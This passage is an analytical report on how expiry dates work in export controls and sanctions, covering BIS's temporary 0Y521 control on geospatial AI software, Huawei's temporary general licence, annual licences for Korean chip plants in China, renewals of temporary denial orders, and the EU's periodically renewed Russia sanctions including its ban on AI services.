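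1. The Commerce Department decides, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. BIS publishes a description, and the licence requirement begins.
2. The class lasts one year. In that time the government tries to submit a proposal for a shared control to Wassenaar or a similar group, or decides whether another ECCN or EAR99 fits the item better.
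3. BIS may extend the class for a second and a third year, but only if the government has submitted a proposal.
4. After three years, the Under Secretary who heads BIS may extend it again by finding that this serves US national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish the finding.

The proposal does not have to succeed, so a foreign government that blocks the shared control cannot stop BIS from extending the American one.

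The 2011 draft set a maximum of three years. Some companies and other commenters objected that this was too long. BIS replied that three years might sometimes be too short for international negotiations, and it added the Under Secretary's power to extend, so the final rule has no upper limit.

Exporters also cannot appeal a classification in the series. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* that the rule made it easier for BIS to "control first, ponder later". BIS responded to similar worries by saying that the series was transparent, that it would use the series only for items that met a fairly high standard, and that each classification would expire after a year unless extended. BIS thus used the expiry date to help justify imposing a control before anyone had settled its permanent form.

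### What the geospatial AI control covered

BIS used the series for a form of AI in January 2020, when it added an entry under ECCN 0D521. The entry covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model widely used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of data points in a coordinate system, such as a digital model of the ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled the software only if it did all of the following:

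1. It had a graphical interface in which the user could pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples that did and did not show the object of interest.
2. It adjusted the positive examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the neural network on both sets of examples to detect the object.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in new imagery, by matching the rotational pattern of the examples with that of objects in the imagery.

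An analyst might mark a few dozen trucks in satellite pictures taken at different angles and in different light. The software makes the trucks look more alike, trains a network on them, and searches other pictures for more trucks. The entry would not have covered a program that did all this without a graphical interface, so a developer could have avoided the control with a fairly small change.

The geographical reach was wide by comparison. Exports to every country except Canada required a licence, even those to close allies, and the only exception was for the US government's own use. Officials reviewed applications case by case to judge whether the export could strengthen a country's military in a way that destabilised its region. Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software* explains that the control applied to American software anywhere in the world and to foreign software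 inside the United States. It could also apply when a company shared source code with a foreign employee. Competitors abroad were free to sell products with no American content, which is why BIS prefers controls shared with other countries where it can get them.

### Two extensions and a third date

The United States submitted its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. In *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this as its reason for extending the control to January 2022. A year later it extended the control to January 2023. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that Wassenaar had held only limited discussions in 2021, again because of the pandemic, and that the government needed more time to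 pursue its proposal in 2022.

BIS published both extensions on the day the control was due to end, so exporters had little or no notice of whether they would still need a licence the next day. Each extension changed one date in a table. BIS called the changes "merely technical" and wrote that they did not alter any right, obligation or prohibition. That is hard to accept, because the licence requirement would have ended without the new date. Neither document contains evidence about the software, such as how well it worked, who wanted to buy it or whether foreign companies sold something similar.

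The table is now in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. A copy checked in June 2026 still gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99, and it lists no amendment after January 2022. Another extension would have required a change to the table, so the temporary control appears to have lapsed on 6 January 2023. The table would not show whether BIS moved the software to a permanent ECCN, because that entry would be elsewhere on the control list.

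The table still gives the full description of the software, so a reader who missed the expiry date could easily think the control was in force. It also still lists an epoxy that hides sensitive components from X-ray imaging, almost ten years after that entry's expiry date of 16 November 2016. BIS has removed other entries from the table, including biosensor systems and their software, which were once listed in the same series.

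### Did the sunset work, or did a stalled forum end the control?

If BIS let the control lapse deliberately, the sunset worked as intended. The series exists to give officials time to choose a permanent control or decide that an item needs none. BIS had shown that it knew the expiry date by twice acting on exactly the right day. It could have kept the control without foreign agreement, either through a finding by the Under Secretary or by writing its own permanent entry. Three months earlier, BIS had introduced its AI chip controls without an expiry date, so it was plainly willing to control AI products without waiting for Wassenaar.

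The control's narrowness is also consistent with a deliberate choice. Its four criteria were easy to design around, and requiring a licence for sales to almost every ally is expensive for American companies if foreign competitors do not face the same requirement. If other governments had heard the proposal and rejected it, BIS would have had a good reason to stop.

But BIS never published a judgement that the software had become harmless or that the control had failed. The only reason it gave for both extensions was that Wassenaar had not properly considered the proposal. On that account, two of the three years passed without the discussion that the time limit was supposed to allow. The third year was 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made consensus harder to reach. Russia is a member of Wassenaar and could have blocked a control on software with obvious military uses. If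 it did, the proposal's failure would be weak evidence of whether the control was worth having.

Wassenaar had not stopped working altogether, however. Members adopted some changes in December 2021, which the Bureau of Industry and Security put into American law through *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). They adopted others in December 2022, about a month before the geospatial control's last date, according to the bureau's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023). These decisions weaken the idea that no proposal could have succeeded, though they don't show whether members discussed the geospatial one.

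A stalled forum can explain why the software did not get a shared control, but not fully why the American control ended, because BIS could have extended it with only a finding by its own Under Secretary. Officials most likely no longer thought the control was worth keeping for a fourth year, though they may simply have been occupied with the chip rules. These explanations are hard to tell apart because BIS must publish a notice when it extends a control but can let one lapse without giving a reason.

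## Licences and orders that run for months: Huawei, chip plants in China and denial orders

Some expiry dates apply to named companies instead of a whole class of products. BIS usually decides whether to renew without a vote in Congress or the agreement of a foreign government. For 15 months, companies could keep servicing Huawei's existing networks and phones only because BIS kept extending a temporary permission. Samsung and SK Hynix now need a new licence each year to supply their Chinese chip plants with American equipment. A lapse hurts the company in these cases, but it helps a company under a temporary denial order, which bars that company from American exports. BIS has renewed one such order, against an Iranian airline, more than 30 times since 2008.

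### Huawei's temporary general licence

BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Companies then needed a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. This immediately caused problems for customers who already had Huawei equipment, including small phone carriers in rural America.

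Four days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general licence, which companies can use without applying for it. The *Temporary General License* (2019) kept Huawei on the Entity List but lifted the new licence requirement for some transactions, mainly running existing networks, supporting existing phones and dealing with security flaws. Products that had needed a licence before the listing still needed one.

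BIS extended the permission five times. The reasons in the table come from the Commerce Department's announcements.

| Announced | New end date | Length | Notice before the old date | What the department said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 (original) | 19 August 2019 | About 90 days | – | Network operators needed time to make other arrangements |
| 19 August 2019 | 18 November 2019 | About 90 days | None | Customers needed more time to move away from Huawei |
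| 18 November 2019 | 16 February 2020 | 90 days | None | Carriers in remote areas would otherwise be unable to serve customers |
| 13 February 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 45 days | Three days | Rural carriers were still looking for alternatives |
| 10 March 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 44 days | Three weeks | It invited comments on whether to extend again |
| 15 May 2020 | 13 August 2020 | 90 days | None | Rural carriers needed time but should speed up, and the permission might then end |

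BIS explained even less in the legal texts. In the November 2019 extension and in the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020), published that May, it wrote only that the US government "has decided to extend" the licence. No rule required BIS to find that carriers still needed the licence or that extending it was safe.

BIS announced three of the five extensions on the day the permission was due to end. Brown, Shane and colleagues (2019) alerted their law firm's clients to one of these on 18 November 2019, in *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License*. The Federal Register printed the official text of the August, November, February and May extensions two or three days after the old end date.

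BIS also used the August 2019 renewal to clarify which transactions the licence allowed and to change the statements that companies had to obtain to use it. By November the licence covered 114 Huawei affiliates, because BIS had listed more of them. BIS had to name each affiliate, but under the paused ownership rule it would not need to name companies in which Huawei owns at least half.

The length of an extension was a poor guide to what BIS would do next. After two short extensions in early 2020 that suggested it was losing patience, BIS granted another 90 days. The department's written warning in May was a better guide. BIS let the licence end on 13 August 2020, and four days later announced a permanent but much narrower permission for sharing information needed for security research on existing networks. The same day it listed 38 more Huawei affiliates and tightened its limits on foreign-made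 chips that use American technology. Most other dealings that the licence had allowed again needed individual licences, which BIS would presumably refuse.

A grace period that BIS first set at 90 days had lasted almost 15 months. The repeated deadlines probably did little to hurry the carriers, who had good reason to expect another extension as long as rural customers depended on Huawei equipment.

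### From open-ended status to annual licences for chip plants

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and Taiwan's TSMC makes processors there. All three need American equipment to run their plants. When BIS restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK Hynix temporary waivers. In October 2023 it replaced the waivers with "validated end-user" status, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). BIS said at the time that it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies.

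Under this arrangement BIS approves a particular foreign plant and lists the items suppliers may ship to it without applying for a licence each time. The status had no end date, so the plants could keep importing equipment unless BIS withdrew their status.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 29 August 2025 that it was withdrawing validated end-user status from foreign-owned chip plants in China. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the status from Samsung's plant and two that belonged to SK Hynix. The rule still listed one of the SK Hynix plants as Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), although SK Hynix had bought it from Intel earlier that year. Taiwanese-owned operations lost the status too, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* explains.

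The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the status a "loophole" because no American-owned chip plant in China had it, and said the change would put foreign companies on equal terms with their competitors. The companies had 120 days from publication of the rule, until 31 December 2025, to get licences. BIS said it intended to approve licences for what they needed to run their existing plants, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

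The open-ended status lasted a little over two years. BIS had to publish a decision to end it, and the companies got four months' notice. Huawei's customers, by contrast, often learned on the last day whether their permission would continue.

At the end of December 2025, the United States approved annual licences that let Samsung and SK Hynix ship chipmaking equipment to their Chinese plants during 2026. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* describes this as temporary breathing space after long-term exemptions. TSMC said in early January that it had received an annual licence for its plant in Nanjing.

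If an annual licence lapses, the plant can still make chips with the equipment it has. But machines wear out and need parts, and the company could not freely buy American replacements, so output would probably fall over time. An annual licence also makes long-term planning harder, since a new production line takes much longer than a year to pay for itself.

#### Why memory chips matter for AI

AI data centres need large amounts of memory as well as processors. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor comes mainly from plants in South Korea, but data centres also store data on NAND, a type of memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian, China. Techzine reports that strong demand from AI data centres and limited supply have made older generations of memory attractive again, and that the Korean companies' Chinese plants are especially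 important for making them.

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until at least 2030, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). A lapse in the licences could therefore make storage scarcer and more expensive for AI companies everywhere, including American ones. That gives US officials a reason to keep the plants running even if they want to stop the plants from expanding.

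#### Negotiating the licence for 2027

In early November 2026, less than two months before the current licence was due to end, SK Hynix was still negotiating a licence for equipment to maintain its Dalian plant in 2027. *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard and based on unnamed sources, links these talks to a larger dispute over expansion.

SK Hynix wants a separate licence to fill empty factory space in Dalian with American equipment. It says higher production there would help pay for two NAND plants that its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to build in Marcy, New York. The investment would be about $45 billion and could reach $100 billion over time.

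The two sides disagree about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix argues that installing machines in the cleanroom would not add capacity, because it built the room in 2023. This is a generous reading, since the room cannot produce chips until the machines are installed. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, held to the August 2025 position in a meeting in late October. But the Commerce Department had not formally refused the licence, and SK Hynix kept rewriting its application in consultation with officials.

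Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly 10 times between late August and early November. They also met officials at the Treasury Department, which would have to waive its own investment restrictions before SK Hynix could buy the equipment. The Treasury officials said they would wait to see what Commerce did.

Solidigm also faced the expiry of a federal tax credit for investment in chip plants at the end of 2026, as the head of the county where it would build pointed out. The company said in early November that it had not decided where to build, or whether to go ahead with any particular plan. The case is fairly good evidence that uncertainty about licences can hold up investment, although Solidigm also had trouble raising money. SK Hynix had stopped looking into a stock market listing for Solidigm in October, citing market conditions.

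Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks burdening the companies whose investment it wants. Lee notes that China's state-run Global Times used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. The licences for 2026 weaken Lee's argument somewhat, since officials let the plants keep running. So far the main harms have been uncertainty and lost growth. The harm would be much greater if BIS did not approve maintenance equipment for 2027.

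Annual renewal lets officials reopen the terms, but it also gives the company a regular chance to offer something in return. A New York factory has no obvious bearing on whether equipment in Dalian would help China's military, so if the offer affects the decision, the renewal will depend partly on industrial policy. Holders of some AI chip licences face a further risk, because bills before Congress would terminate existing licences by statute.

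### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order bars a person or company from taking part in exports subject to the EAR, and others from supplying them with such items. It is a preventive measure that can come before anyone has proved a violation, unlike the five-year ban that BIS imposed on Micei as a penalty. BIS's Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue one without first hearing from the company.

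To get a temporary denial order, BIS's investigators must persuade the Assistant Secretary that it is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation". Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, a violation can be imminent because it is about to happen or because it is likely, and the investigators do not need to know when it would happen. They can rely on evidence that an earlier violation was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, rather than technical or negligent.

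The order lasts up to 180 days. A renewal works as follows:

1. At least 20 days before the order expires, BIS files a written request with its reasons, including any new circumstances, and sends it to the company.
2. The company can oppose the request in writing, with evidence, up to seven days before the expiry date. The Assistant Secretary can accept a submission up to five days before it for good cause.
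3. If the company asks for a hearing, the Assistant Secretary must hold one. It normally consists only of oral argument, and the only issue is whether the order is still needed to prevent an imminent violation.
4. The Assistant Secretary decides. If nobody opposes the request, this can happen without a hearing.

If BIS files a renewal request on the last permitted day, the company normally has only 13 days to respond. BIS can also extend an order to "related persons", such as affiliates or business partners, to prevent evasion. Related persons cannot oppose the renewal, but they can appeal against their own inclusion.

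A company can appeal against a temporary denial order at any time to an administrative law judge, but the order stays in force during the appeal. The judge only recommends a decision to the Under Secretary, who makes the final decision. The procedure gives a company more rights than the Huawei licence gave carriers, but BIS officials decide both the renewal and the final appeal.

An appeal can also come too late to matter. In February 2026, Hans De Geetere and a related company asked a judge to vacate an order from August 2022. Under the 180-day limit, that order would have ended in February 2023 unless renewed. The judge recommended dismissing the appeal as moot, in a decision the Bureau of Industry and Security published in May 2026.

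#### Renewals of up to a year

In August 2023 BIS began to allow renewals of temporary denial orders for up to a year against companies that appear to violate the rules repeatedly. For these longer renewals, the Federal Register's *Revisions of Temporary Denial Order Provisions To Allow for Extended Renewals* (2023) requires BIS to give specific facts about apparent violations since the order began and explain why the extra time is appropriate. If BIS cannot do this, it can still seek another 180 days under the ordinary test.

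BIS mainly had airlines in mind. It had issued an order against Russia's Aeroflot in April 2022 and renewed it in October 2022 and March 2023 because the airline apparently kept flying aircraft subject to American controls. BIS argued that longer renewals would deter violations and warn other companies more clearly. Longer renewals also halve the number of times BIS must justify an order, although a company can still appeal between renewals.

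#### The order against Mahan Airways

BIS issued its order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, in March 2008, after finding evidence that the airline had knowingly taken three American-made Boeing 747s to Iran without permission. The Federal Register (2025) lists more than 30 renewals. BIS renewed the order roughly every six months until 2023 and about once a year since then.

Investigators had plenty of evidence to support the early renewals. Mahan kept flying the aircraft and registered them in Iran. In January 2010 its chairman told a British court that it had 158,000 forward bookings for them and would rather pay damages than ground them. A year later Mahan told the court that the planes were no longer flying but "could immediately go back into service". BIS treated this as evidence that more violations were likely. It also found that Mahan had carried computer motherboards from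 the United Arab Emirates to Iran in 2009, in violation of the order.

Renewals have sometimes narrowed the order. In September 2009 BIS dropped the Balli Group, a British business, and its related companies from the order. Two of those companies later agreed to a settlement that included a $15 million civil penalty. BIS can remove a party by leaving it out of the renewal request, so a renewal gives officials a chance to reconsider who belongs on the order.

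BIS requested the 2025 renewal on 22 September, more than five weeks before the order was due to expire. Nobody opposed the request, and BIS granted another extended renewal because Mahan appeared to have kept violating the rules.

The Mahan order has lasted longer than many permanent laws, but BIS had to set out its evidence in public at each renewal. The renewals suggest that an expiry date offers little protection to a company that keeps violating the rules and does not contest the renewal requests. Even if the order lapsed, Mahan could not import Boeing aircraft freely, because exports of such planes to Iran need permission under other rules.

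#### AI chip cases and restrictions without expiry dates

In prominent AI chip cases in 2026, officials have used measures that do not need renewal. In November BIS added seven entities in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including Singapore-based Megaspeed and a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a significant risk that the entities would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba has denied ever diverting restricted chips.

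The US investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024. A temporary denial order could in principle have stopped exports to the company during the investigation, if BIS had enough evidence of an imminent violation. But officials would have had to give fresh reasons to renew it, whereas the Entity List entry stays in force until they remove it.

Prosecutors can also act without BIS. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people accused of conspiring to send servers with advanced American AI technology to China and using false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors. A criminal case can punish past exports, but charging individuals does not automatically stop their business partners from buying more chips.

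### Who has to act before the date

The default determines who suffers if officials are slow.

| Measure | If nobody acts | What it takes to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's temporary general licence | The permission ends | BIS publishes an extension |
| Validated end-user status | The permission continues | BIS publishes a rule withdrawing it |
| Annual licence for a chip plant | The permission ends | The company applies and BIS approves |
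| Temporary denial order | The restriction ends | BIS requests a renewal, with evidence, at least 20 days ahead |

BIS has little reason to hurry when it controls a permission that will expire. It can wait until the last day, as it did with Huawei, or keep discussing an application without refusing it. With a denial order, BIS loses the restriction if it misses the date, so its officials have to start early. Under the 20-day rule, the company also gets a warning and something specific to answer. A similar rule for permissions would help companies plan, but would make it harder for officials to respond to late changes in security or diplomacy.

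Companies prepare for the chance that a permission will end. Huawei appears to have stockpiled in 2019, when its inventories rose by 73 per cent, according to its annual report. This is weak evidence that the licence's expiry dates mattered, because the licence never covered parts for new products. Huawei was more likely responding to the Entity List itself and to the risk of tighter rules.

Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese chipmaking equipment in case the United States tightens its controls on exports and maintenance. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news outlet, says the Chinese machines are 20 to 30 per cent cheaper than Western ones, which alone might justify some of the tests. Testing the machines also doesn't mean the companies will rely on them in production. But if the equipment works well enough, the annual licence will give American officials less influence over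 the plants, and Chinese toolmakers will gain two of the world's largest memory producers as customers.

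## European Union sanctions on Russia, renewed every six months

The European Union has restricted trade with Russia since 2014 under a decision that expires on a set date unless the member states renew it unanimously. Since November 2025 the restrictions have included a ban on selling AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and Russian companies. For over a decade the member states renewed the decision for six months at a time, and some asked for something in return. In June 2026 they renewed it for a full year for the first time, so the trade restrictions now run to 31 July 2027. That September they renewed a separate blacklist of people and organisations for three years.

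### A decision that expires and a regulation that does not

EU sanctions normally require two legal acts. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, first adopts a decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union. Any one government can block the decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The Council then adopts a regulation, which binds companies and individuals directly. The regulation needs only a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

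*Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2014), adopted by the Council of the EU, sets out the trade restrictions, and Regulation 833/2014 gives them effect. Only the decision has an expiry date, so the regulation's text could in theory remain in place after the decision lapses. But the EU treaties let the Council adopt such a regulation only where a decision provides for the restriction. A company accused of breaking the regulation after the decision had lapsed would therefore have a strong argument that the ban no longer had a legal basis. It is safest to assume that the two end together.

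The blacklist has its own decision and regulation. These freeze the assets of listed people and organisations, bar the people from entering the EU, and forbid anyone in the EU to give either money or other economic resources to those listed.

| | Economic measures | Individual listings |
|---|---|---|
| What they restrict | Trade, finance, energy, technology and services for Russia | Assets and travel of about 3,000 people and organisations |
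| Usual end dates before the 2026 changes | 31 January and 31 July | 15 March and 15 September |
| Last six-month renewal | December 2025, to 31 July 2026 | March 2026, to 15 September 2026 |
| Latest renewal | June 2026, for 12 months | September 2026, for 36 months |
| Current end date | 31 July 2027 | 22 September 2029 |

The economic measures share a single end date. *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (EEAS, 2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, lists dual-use technology, seaborne crude oil, banks and broadcasters among their targets. A government that opposed only the ban on AI services could not end it by refusing to renew the measures without ending the oil ban too. The blacklist is easier to change in part, because governments can drop one name and renew the rest.

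### The restrictions that reach AI

Regulation 833/2014 restricts chips and computers in two ways. It bans exports to Russia of items on the EU's general dual-use control list, with narrow exceptions. It also bans exports of a longer list of goods that might contribute to Russia's military or technological strength, including many ordinary processors, memory chips and computers that can be exported to most other countries without a licence. The EU's 19th sanctions package, adopted on 23 October 2025, added further limits on microelectronics, according to Chambers' *EU releases 19th sanctions package against Russia and Belarus*.

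The same package added AI to the regulation's list of banned services in Article 5n. The ban covers "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference", where inference means running a trained model. It also covers high-performance and quantum computing. Crowell & Moring's *EU adopts 19th sanctions package against Russia* (2025) notes that the ban includes access to computing on graphics processing units, the chips most AI developers use. The law firm Ashurst gives the start date as 25 November 2025, about a month after the package.

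A European AI company therefore cannot sell a Russian retailer access to its model, and a European data centre cannot rent the retailer processors to train one. Neither phrase contains a numerical threshold, unlike the American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power. The ban applies to Russian organisations in general, not only to the state. Under the package, companies now also need prior authorisation to provide the Russian government with any service, including services the article does not mention, as Mondaq explains.

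The chip bans and the AI service bans will both end on 31 July 2027 unless the Council renews the decision. None of these restrictions has a separate expiry date.

### The June 2026 renewal, from summit to publication

The latest renewal of the economic measures took about a week once the leaders had agreed:

1. On 18 June the heads of state and government, meeting as the European Council, agreed to extend the measures for 12 months.
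2. A draft dated 23 June turned this into a legal text, on a proposal from the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. The draft is the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2026).
3. On 25 June the Council adopted the text as the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/1437* (2026).
4. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 26 June, and it took effect the next day.

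This gave exporters almost five weeks' notice before the old end date, far more than BIS gave for most of its Huawei extensions. The renewal replaced one sentence of the 2014 decision, which now reads "This Decision shall apply until 31 July 2027."

The Council gave its reasons in a few lines, citing a United Nations resolution that demanded Russia withdraw from Ukraine. It wrote that the measures should stay as long as Russia's illegal actions continue to violate basic rules of international law. It did not assess whether the sanctions were working, what they cost European companies, or whether Russia could buy the same chips elsewhere. The US Export Administration Act of 1979 required the president to weigh questions like these before extending foreign policy controls. The EU's renewal depends much more on votes than on the written reasons.

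A change of government in Hungary made the twelve-month extension possible. Former prime minister Viktor Orbán had repeatedly used the renewals to press other governments for concessions (Pakhnyuk, 2026, *EU leaders agree to 12-month extension of Russia sanctions*). He had also consistently blocked a one-year extension, according to Bluewin's *EU Extends Sanctions Against Russia for the First Time by Twelve Months*. Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in an election, agreed to it.

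### What governments have asked for in return

#### Hungary in January 2025

Hungary's best-known delay concerned the economic sanctions due to end on 31 January 2025. EU governments usually settled the January renewal in December, but Orbán withheld consent, saying he wanted to wait until Donald Trump took office on 20 January. Hungary then sought the EU's support in a dispute with Ukraine, which had stopped the transit of Russian gas through its pipelines on 1 January, when a contract ended.

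Hungary agreed to the renewal on 27 January, four days before the deadline, after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. The Commission promised to continue talks with Ukraine about gas supplies, involve Hungary in them, and ask Ukraine for assurances about oil pipelines to the EU. The Council then extended the measures to 31 July (JURIST, *European Council renews sanctions against Russia for another 6 months*, 2025).

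The statement was a small concession, since it did not restore the gas flow or remove any sanction. But for several weeks, a dispute about pipelines had put every restriction in the decision at risk, including the bans on chips.

#### Names on the blacklist

Renewals of the blacklist have produced more tangible concessions. In March 2025 the EU removed the oligarch Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor, the Russian sports minister Mikhail Degtyaryov, and a sister of the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov. According to RFE/RL, the removals resulted from bargaining over the renewal. Hungary and Slovakia demanded more removals before the September 2025 renewal.

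Orbán's defeat did not end the practice. When the listings came up for renewal in September 2026, France joined Slovakia in asking the EU to remove Usmanov. On 14 September, a day before the listings were due to expire, the member states' ambassadors agreed to extend them by only seven days. The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) quotes a French diplomatic source who spoke of "a specific national security issue".

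According to Eunews' *EU agreement on sanctions against Moscow, but two oligarchs are excluded* (2026), France wanted Azerbaijan to release several French citizens, and Usmanov has close ties to the Azerbaijani government. Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) also describes his removal from the sanctions list as part of a prisoner release. Azerbaijan had denied such a deal the week before. Luxembourg also demanded the removal of the banker Mikhail Fridman, who was suing the country for nearly €15 billion.

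On Monday 21 September, the ambassadors agreed to remove both men and renew the other listings for three years instead of six months. They then began a written procedure, in which governments approve a text without meeting, but Latvia objected. Without agreement, the sanctions on all of the roughly 3,000 people and organisations would have ended at midnight on Tuesday, according to *EU prodloužila protiruské sankce. Vyškrtla dva miliardáře*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24.

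Latvia gave way that afternoon and abstained. Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026) reports that Estonia did the same and that the three Baltic states put both men on their own national sanctions lists. Babel's *EU to extend personal sanctions against Russia for three years* quotes a statement in which the Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, described the choice as "between a bad and a much worse one".

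Latvia also got commitments from France. Its government said these included more French troops in Latvia, especially for air defence, and talks on joining France's nuclear deterrence initiative, according to London Loves Business' *Latvia forced into 'difficult' EU compromise over Putin oligarchs*. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions tightened until 2029* (2026) reports that in the end the Council did not renew the listings of three people and one organisation, and removed three people who had died.

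France strongly supports Ukraine, so the September dispute undermines the idea that only governments friendly to Russia misuse renewals. Any government with an urgent problem of its own can use the deadline, because the others would rather remove two names from the list than let the sanctions on 3,000 lapse. Latvia could not use its veto to keep the two men on the list, because blocking the renewal would have lifted the sanctions on them and everyone else.

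### Why the EU moved the central bank freeze

In December 2025 the EU decided that its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets was too important to depend on these renewals. It had imposed the freeze in 2022 under the economic measures. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks, has most of the assets. EU governments were discussing how to use them to support a loan to Ukraine, and some feared that a single veto would force the EU to return the money to Russia, as Mondaq's *EU fast tracks new Russia and Belarus sanctions* explains.

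The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) therefore used a different part of the treaties, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, to ban any transfer of the assets. Article 122 lets the Council respond to serious economic difficulties by qualified majority, so Hungary and Slovakia could not stop the regulation by voting against it.

To use Article 122, the Council had to present the freeze as economic policy. It argued that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights in the EU, which would damage European economies directly. It also argued that a longer war would create more uncertainty and force EU governments to spend more on Ukraine and on their own economies. The Council noted that average annual growth in the median member state in 2022 and 2023 had already been 1.9 percentage points below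 the forecast made before the invasion.

The regulation also has no fixed end date, so the freeze continues unless the Council ends it. The Commission must review the regulation every year. The Council expects to end the freeze when Russia has stopped the war, Ukraine has received enough reparations to rebuild without economic consequences for the EU, and Russia's actions no longer seriously threaten the EU economy. Even then, the Commission would have to propose the change and the Council would have to adopt it. Before December 2025 one government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it, but now even a majority of governments may not be large enough to end it.

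Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, so the Council exceeded its powers by adopting it under an economic article. It also warns that a flawed legal basis could endanger the assets' role as security for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. Kreilinger, in *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), calls the move a "legal workaround" and also sees legal risks. The Russian central bank has asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). If the bank won, the EU might again have to rely on the older freeze, which the European Commission described as complementary to the new ban.

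The change of legal basis is good evidence that EU officials took the risk of a veto seriously, since they accepted a lawsuit to avoid it, but it is weaker evidence that a veto was likely. By then the governments had renewed the economic measures more than 20 times without a lapse. Even a small risk may have seemed too high, because the EU could not have recovered the money once it reached Russia. A lapse in the ban on AI services would do less permanent damage, because a European provider could cut off its Russian customers as soon as the ban returned. Chips are more like money, since the EU could not get them back after delivery.

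The Council would find it harder to protect the AI restrictions in the same way, because it would have to show that letting a Russian company rent processors threatens to cause serious economic difficulties in the EU. That argument requires many more steps than the one for the central bank's reserves.

### What would happen to AI exports and services if a renewal failed

If the sanctions lapsed, exporters would still need a licence to send some AI products to Russia under the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, which has no expiry date. The regulation requires a licence to export any item on its control list to almost any country outside the EU, and national authorities decide on applications. The list covers some high-performance chips and computers, and in 2025 the Commission added quantum computers, more chipmaking equipment and certain advanced computing components. Whether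 a particular AI chip needed a licence would depend on its specifications.

| Transaction | While the economic measures apply | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| A chip on the EU dual-use list goes to a Russian company | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Needs a national licence |
| An ordinary processor on the sanctions lists goes to the same company | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Generally needs no EU licence |
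| A European data centre rents the company AI processors | Banned | Generally allowed under EU law |
| A European firm sells a server to a blacklisted company | Banned | Still banned until September 2029, under the listings |

Services would change most. The dual-use regulation controls exports of goods, software and technology, along with some technical help and brokering, but it has no general ban on renting out computing power or giving customers access to an AI model. A Russian company that was not on the blacklist could probably buy both from a European supplier.

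The blacklist would still cover some of the most obvious customers. Sberbank, the state-owned bank that develops one of Russia's main AI models, has been on it since 2022. A European company could not sell Sberbank servers, and selling it computing time would carry a serious legal risk.

The dual-use regulation would also be weaker if the EU's 2014 sanctions decision lapsed. The regulation lets authorities require a licence for items that are not on the control list if they are for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU's arms embargo on Russia is in the same decision as the economic measures, and the United Nations has not imposed one. Without the decision, authorities would lose this power over unlisted chips going to Russia. They could still stop unlisted items that might help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but that would not cover most military uses of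 AI.

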